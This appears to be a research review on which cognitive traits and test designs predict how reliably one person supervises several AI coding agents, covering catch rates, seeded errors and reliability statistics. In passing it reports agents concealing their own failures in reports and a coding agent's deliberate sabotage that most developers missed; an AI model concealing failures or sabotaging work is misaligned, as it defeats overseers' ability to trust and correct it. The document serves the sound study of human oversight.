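# Which cognitive traits predict reliable supervision of many AI agents at once

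## What supervising several agents at once demands of a person

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. A supervisor assigns work to agents, monitors them, checks their results and steps in when something goes wrong. One person now often supervises several agents at once, most visibly in software development. Anyone choosing people for this role will want to know which lasting differences between them predict who catches errors, and how strongly. These differences may be in attention, memory, reasoning, readiness to doubt a machine, or knowledge of the work.

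*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer handling three tickets at once, each a written request for one change to a program. Three was the usual number among the developers interviewed for the paper. One session of the coding agent Claude Code builds a user interface feature, a second fixes a bug on the server, and a third writes tests. The bug-fixing agent stops to ask for a clarification. The interface agent finishes, and the developer reviews the result and asks for a dark theme. Suppose also, though this is not in the paper's example, that the third agent has written tests for a billing function that should subtract refunds but ignores them. None of the tests tries a refund, so they all pass, and the session looks exactly like one that has gone well.

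### The job, step by step

Supervision starts before any agent runs, when the developer divides up the work. Two agents that edit the same file can overwrite or contradict each other, and some tickets depend on the outcome of others. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another, and 14 of the 16 developers in their later experiment had already run into conflicting edits. Spotting such dependencies in advance takes knowledge of the program and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems without relying on learned knowledge. The developer must also write down much that a human colleague would already know. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why a constraint matters and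 correct a misreading in conversation. Shared habits and conversation don't reliably ensure that an agent understands a constraint.

The next step is monitoring. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Three agents working without pause would therefore produce text roughly 20 to 26 times faster than one person can read it. The developer reads only samples of the output, and has to keep sampling through waits of unpredictable length. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 daily agent users for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), and one said a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the run in the hope of catching a wrong assumption early, though most found the agent's running record illegible. Monitoring draws on sustained attention,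 and Baum and colleagues call it the hardest part of supervision to perform well over time. One reason is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they stay on watch.

Developers can watch for a signal and still miss it. Four signals usually prompted the developers in the *ParallelPilot* interviews to step in: a finished session, a question, an error, and an unexpected delay. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most consistently. One user interviewed by Pu and colleagues kept missing the end of a run even while watching for it. The relevant ability is attention control, which means staying on what matters and resisting distraction. Applying it here is slightly awkward because the developer must concentrate on one session and still remain open to interruption by the other two. The agent with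 the refund problem signals that it has finished but not that anything is wrong, so the developer will find the fault only by having decided beforehand to look.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, a study of one person directing several simulated robots, Crandall and Cummings (2007) split each interaction into three parts: getting oriented to the robot's situation, deciding what to tell it, and entering the instruction through the interface. They counted separately the time a person takes to choose which robot to serve next and the time a robot loses because the person has lost track of it. With coding agents, getting oriented seems to take the most effort. A developer returning to a waiting agent has to work out what they asked for, what the agent has tried, and why it dropped its first approach. One developer told Long and colleagues that they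 had returned to a window and couldn't remember, or even find, the original instruction. Of the 16 participants in their experiment, 15 had trouble reconstructing agents' decisions and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing.

People differ in two ways that should matter here. One is working memory capacity, which is how much task-relevant information a person can keep active while doing something else. The other is switch cost, the time and accuracy lost when moving from one task to another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a person has to hold in mind to approve the steps of even a single agent: its goal, plan, current state and earlier actions, which are scattered over several places on the screen.

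Most of the known failures occur when people judge the output. The refund error comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people wrote short Python programs with one coding agent. Some of the agent's programs passed the checks provided but contained a fault that the researchers had planted. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They did something beyond running the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness explains little. But they examined a risk that followed from the task's requirements in only 40 cases. In most of the rest, they reran the supplied example or told the agent to check its own work. Participants produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 of those 40 cases, but in five of the 35 they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

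So the largest loss came when people chose what to test. For the billing function, the revealing test is one charge and one equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. To think of it, a person needs to know the work and be somewhat willing to doubt a result that looks complete. Confidence didn't reliably indicate success, since people rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix. Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, most with seven or more years of programming experience, and found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's wrong output, or failing to check it, because the machine is usually right. A supervisor with this habit would be misled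 by the third agent's flawed tests.

Intervening has its own difficulty. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and distinguished two ways of stepping in: giving the agent new instructions and repairing the work by hand. Either way, the developer first has to work out what went wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues saw someone recognise a fault in 30 cases, each consisting of one person working on one task, and four of those cases still ended without a successful repair. When Long and colleagues gave developers a dashboard for following their sessions, the developers felt better informed but not significantly more in control, which suggests that keeping track of agents and steering them make different demands.

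Last, the developer moves on, and should remember the agent left running, because it may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment. The developer should also stay doubtful of the agents' results. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when a visible failure came just before, but 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Only six people supplied those 11 cases, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with over-reliance.

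### Supervisory control

Engineers studied this kind of job long before language models existed, under the name supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as everything a person does when interacting through a computer with a complex and partly automatic process. The name comes from an analogy with a manager who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report summaries of the results.

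Their account has five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the experience. These form loops of different lengths. Small adjustments happen within monitoring, an intervention leads back to new instructions, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions, treating diagnosis as a separate one between monitoring and intervening. The longer list better fits the developer, who may know that the billing total is wrong well before knowing why. Park and colleagues adapt the cycle for coding agents, adding stages for waiting, reviewing finished work, and turning repeated corrections into reusable instructions.

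The early research concerned aircraft, spacecraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants and robots. Most of the evidence on which people supervise well comes from simulations of drones, robots, air traffic control and plant operation, and from laboratory tests that combine several small tasks. In a typical study, by Crandall and Cummings, a participant sent identical simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects and had eight minutes before the maze "blew up". To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something on a camera feed. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. The researchers used measurements like these to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can serve.

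### Traits, states, skills and correlations

A trait is a stable difference between people, such as working memory capacity. A state is a passing condition, such as fatigue or distress. A skill is a learned ability that improves with practice, such as reading Python. A developer might miss the refund error because of any of these, and the remedy depends on which one it was. An employer can select people for a trait, adjust hours and workload to address a state, and address a skill by training people or matching them better to tasks.

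In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, a report for the US Air Force, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) propose that traits influence states, states influence behaviour, and behaviour influences results, with the working environment altering the strength of each link. In their example, a personality trait might predict performance only because it affects how much stress a person feels while multitasking. In a job with less multitasking, the same trait may hardly matter. A result from a drone simulator may therefore not hold in an office.

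Researchers usually express the strength of a prediction as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Zero means that test scores and performance have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they fall exactly on a rising line when plotted against each other. A negative value means that higher scores tend to go with worse performance. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance (how much people differ) that the test accounts for, so a correlation of .30 accounts for 9%. The other 91% comes from other traits, states, skills, the task, luck and measurement error.

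A test that explains nine percent of the variance in performance is almost useless for judging one candidate, but it helps when choosing among many. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of .30 means that about 60 of every 100 people with above-average test scores will also perform above average, compared with 50 by chance.

In a study of people working with an AI agent, Dissanayake and colleagues found a correlation of .34 between participants' ratings of their own Python ability and their success in fixing hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Python ability is a skill rather than a cognitive trait. With only 36 participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from just above zero to about .60.

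### How AI agents differ from the machines in older studies

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured people's traits and then tested how well the same people catch errors across several agents built on language models. The closest studies each did only part of this. The Python experiment counted errors caught but used one agent and no cognitive tests. The *ParallelPilot* experiment used several agents but measured no traits and did not require participants to review code. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closer to the task. In its three experiments, a human worked with several AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced, but three experiments cannot show how people differ. Any claim about which traits matter for supervising AI agents is therefore an inference from studies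 of people supervising other machines, and its strength depends on how the two kinds of supervision differ.

Most obviously, a supervisor of AI agents has more to read than a supervisor of simulated robots. A simulated robot appears as a dot on a map, and in the maze study a warning appeared beside its button whenever it needed something. An agent produces pages of text or code and an even longer record of its steps. Comprehension therefore matters much more, and quick visual scanning probably matters less.

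The errors a supervisor has to catch have changed too. Baum and colleagues note that the classical framework was developed for physical systems with clear ground truth, where a vehicle is either on course or off it. Language models, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, produce open-ended work that often has no single correct answer to compare it with, and agents sometimes give reports that conceal their own failures. Older studies of people waiting for an alarm or an occasional signal are relevant to whether the developer spots a stalled session, but much less relevant to whether anyone catches the refund error, because that task appears to have succeeded.

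The developer's work is also more varied than the maze task. The maze robots were identical and their tasks independent, so a participant who had learned to handle one could handle them all. The developer's three tickets call for different knowledge, and one may depend on another. Returning to a session means recovering a whole line of thought, so working memory and ease of switching plausibly matter here, arguably more than they did in the maze.

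The difference in pace may matter most for choosing tests. Air traffic controllers have to keep up with the traffic, and people in the maze worked against a clock. A developer can usually let a finished session wait, though the agent then sits idle, so raw speed of response should matter less. But supervisors who set their own pace must also decide how long to check. In the Python experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of that gap is the time a repair takes, and part is presumably due to people deciding to keep looking after the checks had passed. An eight-minute maze gives people little chance to make that decision.

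## Defining and measuring reliable supervision

An employer who wants to know which of ten cognitive tests predict good supervision could measure "good" by how many tickets supervisors finish, how many faults they catch, how early they catch them, how few false alarms they raise, or how highly a manager rates them. Ten tests and five outcomes make fifty correlations. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of these would look significant by chance even if no test predicted anything, and the employer could then pick whichever outcome made a favourite test look good. The employer therefore has to choose the outcome before looking at the correlations.

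Different outcomes also favour different people. A supervisor who answers waiting agents within seconds might score well on speed but miss hidden faults. Brady and colleagues ran separate analyses for monitoring, multitasking and overall performance with automation. They also warn that findings tied to present-day systems will have limited value later. This is a reason to choose an outcome that will still apply when the tools change, such as whether a faulty result gets past the supervisor and into use.

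### Five kinds of error

A supervisor can make five kinds of mistake with the billing agent from earlier, whose tests ignore refunds, or with an agent whose work is good.

| Error | In the billing example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fault never seen | The supervisor approves the tests without trying a refund | Share of known faults missed |
| Fault seen late | The supervisor spots the problem after customers have received wrong bills | Time to the flag, and whether it came before use |
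| Fault seen and accepted | The supervisor notices that refunds are missing and approves anyway | Faults the supervisor mentions but lets through |
| Sound output rejected | The supervisor sends back correct billing code | Share of sound outputs flagged |
| Wrong intervention | The supervisor's repair subtracts each refund twice | Whether the repaired work passes an independent check |

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm ran three web tasks at once using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser on the user's behalf. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. A score based on final answers wouldn't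 distinguish the three who needed help noticing the problem from the three who needed help fixing it. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

It wasn't always clear what counted as a fault. One participant received five of six matching recipes and thought that was good enough, which may have been sensible. Three participants who noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day each wanted to handle this differently. Anyone measuring supervision therefore has to write down the requirements beforehand and count only clear breaches as faults.

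Measures of supervision need to record how late people catch errors, separately from whether they catch them. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, a study of simulated air traffic control, scored both how fast and how accurately people intervened when the automation failed to handle a conflict between aircraft. In that job, catching a failure late can be as bad as missing it. With a coding agent, a delay of a few minutes usually matters less than whether the supervisor catches the error before anyone relies on the code.

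### Why throughput and self-ratings mislead

Finished work is the easiest thing to count. Developers using the supervision tool built by Long and colleagues completed tickets at a 63% higher rate, but reported no significant gain in their success at redirecting agents. The tool may still be worth having, but a ticket with the refund error counts the same as one without it, so a supervisor can raise throughput by checking less. *Flow-by-Flow (2026)*, a paper on governing AI output, describes how overloaded reviewers might keep approving and reporting the usual volume of work after they have stopped really reviewing it.

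Supervisors' own assessments of their performance are not much better. Confidence was a poor guide to success in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found that programmers judging AI-written checks on code were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A more helpful display can even make confidence more misleading. One designed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 77%, while confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

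Self-rated thoroughness is a partial exception. In the Python experiment, the sixteen people who caught only one of the two hidden faults rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they caught it. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not reliably check more than those who rated themselves lower. The rating might help someone notice their own lapses, but it won't help an employer rank candidates. Self-rated control has the same weakness, because an employer can't use it to tell a supervisor who is in control from one who merely feels that way.

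### Separating skill from suspicion

Counting the faults people catch is a better start, but a measure of supervision also needs to count false alarms. Suppose agents hand in 200 outputs, 10 of them faulty and 190 sound. Supervisors A and B each catch 7 of the 10 faults, but A also flags 10% of the sound outputs (19 false alarms) and B flags 30% (57). Someone must then recheck 26 outputs to find the seven real faults A caught, and 64 to find the seven B caught.

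Accuracy alone doesn't show whether A or B is the more reliable supervisor either. A judges 178 of the 200 outputs correctly (89%) and B judges 140 correctly (70%), but a supervisor who approved every output without reading it would score 95%.

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and the response criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty output from sound output, and the response criterion is how readily the person calls output faulty. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people overseeing AI, but they also hold that effective oversight takes successful intervention as well as detection.

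The theory supposes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Suspicion of sound outputs follows a bell curve, and suspicion of faulty ones follows another curve of the same width, shifted upwards. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the person raises a flag. To calculate d′, convert each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of cases lies, and subtract:

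d′ = z(share of faulty outputs flagged) − z(share of sound outputs flagged)

For A this is z(.70) − z(.10) = 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81. For B it is z(.70) − z(.30) = 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05. Someone who guesses scores zero.

B matches A's catches by flagging outputs more readily. If B flagged only 10% of sound outputs, as A does, the same sensitivity of 1.05 would yield about 4 catches out of 10. Flagging readily could still be the right policy for payment software, where a missed fault may cost far more than fifty needless rechecks. An employer can change that policy with an instruction, but correcting poor sensitivity probably takes training or a different person.

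Kaufman and Murali's data show a nearly pure criterion effect. For one function that matched brackets, programmers rejected 82% of the wrong checks they saw and 82% of the correct ones, so d′ was about zero. They would still have scored well on a test that counted only the wrong checks they caught. Few people judged each version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

People's willingness to flag varies a lot in real jobs too. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that, among 333 airport security screeners, individuals flagged anywhere from 0% to 19% of ordinary bags. If an employer scored screeners only on the threats they caught, any trait that made people more suspicious would seem to predict skill.

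The method has limits. A perfect catch rate has an infinite z-score, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faults before calculating, and make a matching correction for false alarms. The two curves may also differ in width. Hofer and Schwaninger saw departures from the assumed pattern in screening data and recommend reporting A′, a related index, beside d′. They prefer either index to the catch rate alone.

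### How often people catch AI agents' mistakes

Most measurements from 2026 put the catch rate roughly between a third and two-thirds. In *EduPanel*, for example, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered some of the scores that a system of three AI agents had given to teaching videos, then had 12 experts review the scores. In another study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge a web agent's finished answers using three experimental displays.

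| Study | What people checked | Faulty work caught | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programs by one coding agent, with hidden faults | 39% (caught and fixed) | Not reported |
| Kaufman and Murali | AI-written checks on short functions | 49% | 26% |
| Dong and colleagues | Scores from three agents | 44% | 10% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A web agent's answers | 39% to 65%, depending on the display | 0% to 17% |

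The catch rates for the AI-written checks and the video scores are close, but the false-alarm rates differ much more. Treating each group as one person gives a d′ of roughly 0.6 for the programmers and 1.1 for the video experts. By this measure, the video experts were considerably better at telling good work from bad, although they caught slightly fewer faults.

None of these percentages is a general human catch rate. In the Python experiment, success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, although every task was a short program. Kaufman and Murali took their checks from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, and half the checks people saw were wrong. Participants in the web-agent study could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

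Supervising several agents may well lower the detection rate. The rates in the three X-ray experiments, where a person worked with a team of agents, were lower than any in the table. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which most developers missed deliberate sabotage by a coding agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain more broadly that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. These figures are evidence that misses are common, but they don't predict how many faults a given supervisor will miss at work.

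### Planting errors fairly

To score a supervisor, an employer needs to know which outputs are faulty. One way is to place known faults, called seeded errors, in the work and see whether the supervisor finds them. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

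Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. On average, screeners caught 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted ones. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Seeded errors can therefore help to rank people while overstating everyone's performance.

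The most realistic seeds for AI agents are faults that agents have actually made, written in the agent's own style and placed where such faults occur. Dong and colleagues offer a decent model. They altered scores by at least two points and made them look exactly like the system's ordinary output. Participants knew that the assistant could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with it. The researchers later excluded 8 of 34 altered scores because a fair seed had to be an error that people could verify from the video and on which expert opinion was clear. An employer planting faults in code should likewise ask whether a competent reviewer could find each one with the information provided.

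The rate of faults should also be realistic. The airport software put a threat into 2.9% of bags, whereas two-thirds of the tasks in the Python experiment began with faulty code. A high rate saves time, but people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare, so a high rate probably overstates how reliable they are.

Seeded errors need to vary in severity and difficulty. The video experts caught 29% of altered scores that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. If every error is obvious, nearly everyone will find nearly all of them, and the scores will do little to distinguish better supervisors from worse ones. Hofer and Schwaninger saw this with an easy set of cabin baggage images, where scores from odd and even days correlated at only .33, even after seven months. With a harder set for checked baggage, the correlation was .70 after one month and .94 after sixteen. The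 two systems differed in other ways, but the cabin baggage screeners were already close to the maximum score.

The checked-baggage system also inserted harmless bags, which let the researchers measure false alarms accurately. False alarms are harder to measure in live work, because an output that everyone believes is sound may contain a real fault. An independent reviewer should therefore inspect each rejected output before it counts as a false alarm. The employer must also remove every seeded fault before the work goes into use.

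Seeding stops working when people learn to recognise the seeds. In *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found visual flaws that gave away about one planted image in six, though the effect on detection was small. Familiarity with the images may matter more. Catch rates rose over four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, but the data still couldn't show whether screeners had improved or had come to know the images. Someone supervising AI agents might similarly learn that a strange timestamp or a repeated problem, such as a missing refund, means a test.

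Feedback can also alert people to the test. After the first round of the Python experiment, participants saw how their programs had performed, and one began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The share of hidden faults fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that increase, but a test that people know about may measure how they work when watched. Screeners can also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no planted image. A supervisor who treats checking as a search for planted faults could similarly dismiss an agent's real ones.

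### How many faults a test needs

Ten faults are too few to distinguish a mediocre supervisor from an excellent one. If a supervisor catches seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 40% to 89% (Wilson method).

The number needed to tell two people apart depends on how different they are. If their true catch rates are p₁ and p₂, a rough formula for the number of seeded errors each must face is:

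n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the true rates are 70% and 50%, each person needs about 90 faults. If they are 70% and 60%, each needs about 350. When one output in twenty is faulty, a person must review 1,800 outputs to encounter 90 faults. At six minutes each, that takes 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. Giving both people the same faults reduces the number needed somewhat, because neither can get an easier set by chance.

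Selection requires a reliable score, meaning one in which most of the variation between people reflects real differences rather than luck. The score doesn't have to tell every pair of people apart. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and a common rule of thumb is .70 for rough comparisons between groups and at least .80 when the result affects someone's job. For airport screeners, Buser and colleagues found that reaching .70 took an average of 125 planted images per screener, reaching .80 took 214, and reaching .90 took 481.

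They also confirmed that the Spearman–Brown formula described how reliability grew with the number of images. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Going from 125 images to 10 makes k equal to 0.08, and the predicted reliability drops from .70 to about .16.

Testing supervisors of agents may take somewhat fewer faults than testing airport screeners. Screeners have passed selection and training and mostly score high, so the differences between them are small relative to the chance variation in their scores. If supervisors' true catch rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the faults were equally hard, about 24 faults would give a reliability of .70 and about 40 would give .80. Nobody seems to have measured how much agent supervisors' true catch rates vary, so a pilot test should come before setting a fixed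 number of faults.

The Python experiment gave each participant two hidden faults, which is far too few to sort people by ability. Thirty-five people had usable results for both. If they had all had the same 40% chance of catching each fault, about 17 would have caught exactly one, and the actual number was 16. This doesn't mean the participants were equally able, since self-rated Python skill did predict success.

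An unreliable outcome also hides the traits that predict it. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose that working memory truly correlates .50 with catching faults, and that the memory test has a reliability of .85 and the supervision score a reliability of .50. The observed correlation would then average .50 × √(.85 × .50), or about .33. If the supervision score were only as reliable as one based on ten airport images (.16), the observed correlation would average about .18. A study needs about 70 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .33, and about 230 for .18. A small study may therefore find no relationship simply because it planted too few errors to measure supervision reliably.

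Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation, but an employer should correct only for error in the supervision score. The employer wants to predict how well people really supervise, and luck in that score obscures this. The memory test's errors should stay in the estimate because they will affect every hiring decision made with the test. In this example, the correlation useful to the employer is .33 ÷ √.50, or about .46.

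## Testing working memory, attention control and reasoning

An employer who has a reliable supervision score still needs tests that predict it. Psychologists have standard tests of working memory capacity, attention control and fluid intelligence, most of which take three to twelve minutes each. None of them closely resembles supervising AI agents. The evidence for using them comes mainly from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) for the US Air Force and from large studies of multitasking. Almost all of it concerns tasks in which problems are obvious when they occur, unlike the billing tests' failure to cover refunds.

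### What a person does in each test

Complex span tests are the usual measure of working memory capacity. In one of them, operation span, a person decides whether an equation such as (8 ÷ 2) + 3 = 7 is right and then sees a letter to remember. After three to seven of these pairs, the person has to recall the letters in order, without knowing beforehand how many there will be. The equations make it hard to keep the letters in mind by repeating them. In reading span, the person judges whether sentences make sense instead of checking equations, and in symmetry span they judge whether patterns are symmetrical and remember the positions of red squares. A developer does something similar when keeping one agent's requirements in mind while answering another agent's question.

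Some commercial batteries instead use the n-back test, in which a person views a series of items and says whether each matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. Burgoyne (2025) defends evidence that n-back and complex span tests measure different things, with n-back closer to "updating" (replacing old information with new). However, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive predictors of a common multitasking ability*, found that complex span tests and a mixed group of other memory tests shared 71% of their variance, and treated them as measuring one ability. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which complex span and n-back scores correlated only weakly. Results for one test are therefore poor evidence for the other, even if both are labelled "working memory".

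Raven's matrices is a common test of fluid intelligence. A person sees a three-by-three grid of abstract shapes with the last one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern. In a letter-sets test, the person picks the group of letters that breaks the rule the other groups follow. Given ABCD, JKLM, PQRS, EFGK and TUVW, the answer is EFGK, because its letters are not consecutive.

Attention control is harder to measure. In the classic Stroop test, a person names the colour in which a word appears and ignores what the word means. People take longer when the word BLUE appears in red than when it appears in blue, and the usual score is the difference between the two times. Almost everyone slows down, which makes this a dependable experiment but, oddly, a poor test of individuals. Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control*, explain that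 subtracting the two times removes most of what reliably distinguishes one person from another and leaves the random error behind. If both times have the same reliability and vary equally between people, the reliability of the difference is:

(reliability of each time − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

If the two response times each have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .80, which are typical values, the difference between them has a reliability of .50. If the reliability of each time fell to .80, the difference would have a reliability of zero and would reflect only measurement error. When people in one study repeated the tests about six months later, their two scores correlated at .46 for the Stroop and .23 for the flanker test, in which a person reports the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows.

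Burgoyne and colleagues designed three replacements that avoid subtraction: Stroop Squared, Flanker Squared and Simon Squared. In a sample item from Stroop Squared, the target word RED appears in blue above two possible answers, the words RED and BLUE, which are also in misleading colours. The correct answer is BLUE, because the person must match the colour of the target to the meaning of an answer. They therefore have to switch between colour and meaning on every item.

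Flanker Squared applies the same idea to rows of five arrows. The person picks the answer whose middle arrow points the same way as the outer arrows in the target. In Simon Squared, the person clicks the word, LEFT or RIGHT, that matches the direction of an arrow. Each test has 30 seconds of practice and 90 seconds of scored testing, with one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each error.

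According to *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control*, the three Squared tests have an average internal consistency of .95, meaning that the parts of a test agree closely within one sitting. The average correlation between sittings is .67, below the .80 usually wanted for decisions about someone's job, so an employer should use all three tests together. If the tests correlate with each other at about .50, a combined score should have a retest correlation of roughly .80.

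### The Air Force meta-analysis

Brady and colleagues wanted to know which recruits would work well with automated systems. Existing experiments were small and their results varied, so the researchers averaged the correlations across studies, giving larger samples more weight. In the analysis of performance with automation, they excluded studies in which a person only steered a drone by remote control, because nothing was automated.

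| Characteristic | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Fluid intelligence | No studies found | .40 | .42 |
| Self-rated attention control | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |

The strongest predictor of performance with automation was spatial ability, at .52. People use this ability to mentally rotate a cube or work out which way they would be facing on a map. The result is unsurprising for people who steer simulated vehicles around a display, and Brady and colleagues suggest the link may be weaker when the work has no visual element. Someone reading a coding agent's output has no map, so I expect the link to be much weaker there.

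Part of it may still hold, because spatial tests also involve reasoning. In one well-known spatial test, a person imagines folding a sheet of paper, punching a hole through it and unfolding it. Redick and colleagues used that test as a measure of fluid intelligence, and it correlated at .44 with Raven's matrices. Brady and colleagues found no studies of fluid intelligence and performance with automation, so their averages can't show whether people with high spatial scores did well because they could picture the scene or because they reasoned well.

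The figures for attention control come from questionnaires in which people rated how well they focus and shift their attention, which is different from showing it in a timed test. Job candidates also have a reason to rate themselves highly that volunteers in an experiment mostly don't have. The .33 figure is therefore poor evidence for either the Squared tests or a questionnaire given to applicants.

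Conscientiousness (being careful, organised and self-disciplined) has the most puzzling pattern of the personality traits. More conscientious people did better with automation and at monitoring, but slightly worse at multitasking. The correlation with multitasking is only −.07, though it was negative in every study Brady and colleagues found. They suggest that careful people spend too long on details and get to other tasks late. They also describe an experiment in which conscientious people relied less on automation under heavy workload and missed more tasks.

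For someone supervising AI agents, the same habit could be a strength. A developer who spends ten minutes on the billing tests while two other agents sit idle would look slow if the employer counted finished tickets, but would be more likely to test a refund. So conscientiousness might predict better or worse supervision depending on which outcome the employer measured.

The remaining personality results are weak or uncertain. Agreeableness correlated at .15 with performance with automation, and openness to experience had no significant relationship with it. The average correlation for extraversion was near zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −.44 to .36, so the effect could be substantial in either direction. More extraverted people did slightly worse at monitoring (−.15). A liking for multitasking hardly predicted multitasking performance (.06). How people said they cope with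 stress was more strongly related to monitoring performance, which correlated at .34 with concentrating on solving the problem and −.33 with trying to avoid it.

The main weakness of these averages is that the studies were small. The interval for the relationship between conscientiousness and performance with automation runs from .08 to .42. There were also too few studies of personality and automation to test whether conditions such as the type of task or the amount of training strengthen or weaken the relationship. This matters a great deal because an employer would be applying the results to a new kind of task. Many of the experiments used very short personality questionnaires, some with only ten questions for five traits. These tend to be unreliable, so the true relationships with personality may be stronger than the averages suggest.

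Brady and colleagues give a correlation of +.31 between boredom proneness and performance with automation, which would mean that easily bored people did better, but the sign may be wrong. Their literature review links boredom proneness to failures of sustained attention, and they explain the correlation by saying that attention is hard to maintain during long periods of monitoring, which fits a negative correlation. Their report also calls the monitoring results "multitasking" results in another place, so an editing slip is quite possible. The sign needs checking against the report's results table and the original studies before anyone uses boredom proneness to select people.

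Video game experience also correlated with performance, at .30. The studies measured how often people played, not how well. Brady and colleagues doubt claims that playing improves cognitive skills, and point out that researchers often compared heavy players with people who never played, which exaggerates differences. Players may have been more comfortable with simulators that resembled games, which would help them little in judging a program.

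### Whether multitasking is one ability

An employer could use almost any convenient multitasking test if some people are good at multitasking in general, but the test would have to resemble the job if people are good only at particular combinations of tasks. Redick and colleagues examined which is true with 534 people aged 18 to 30, who each completed three two-hour sessions.

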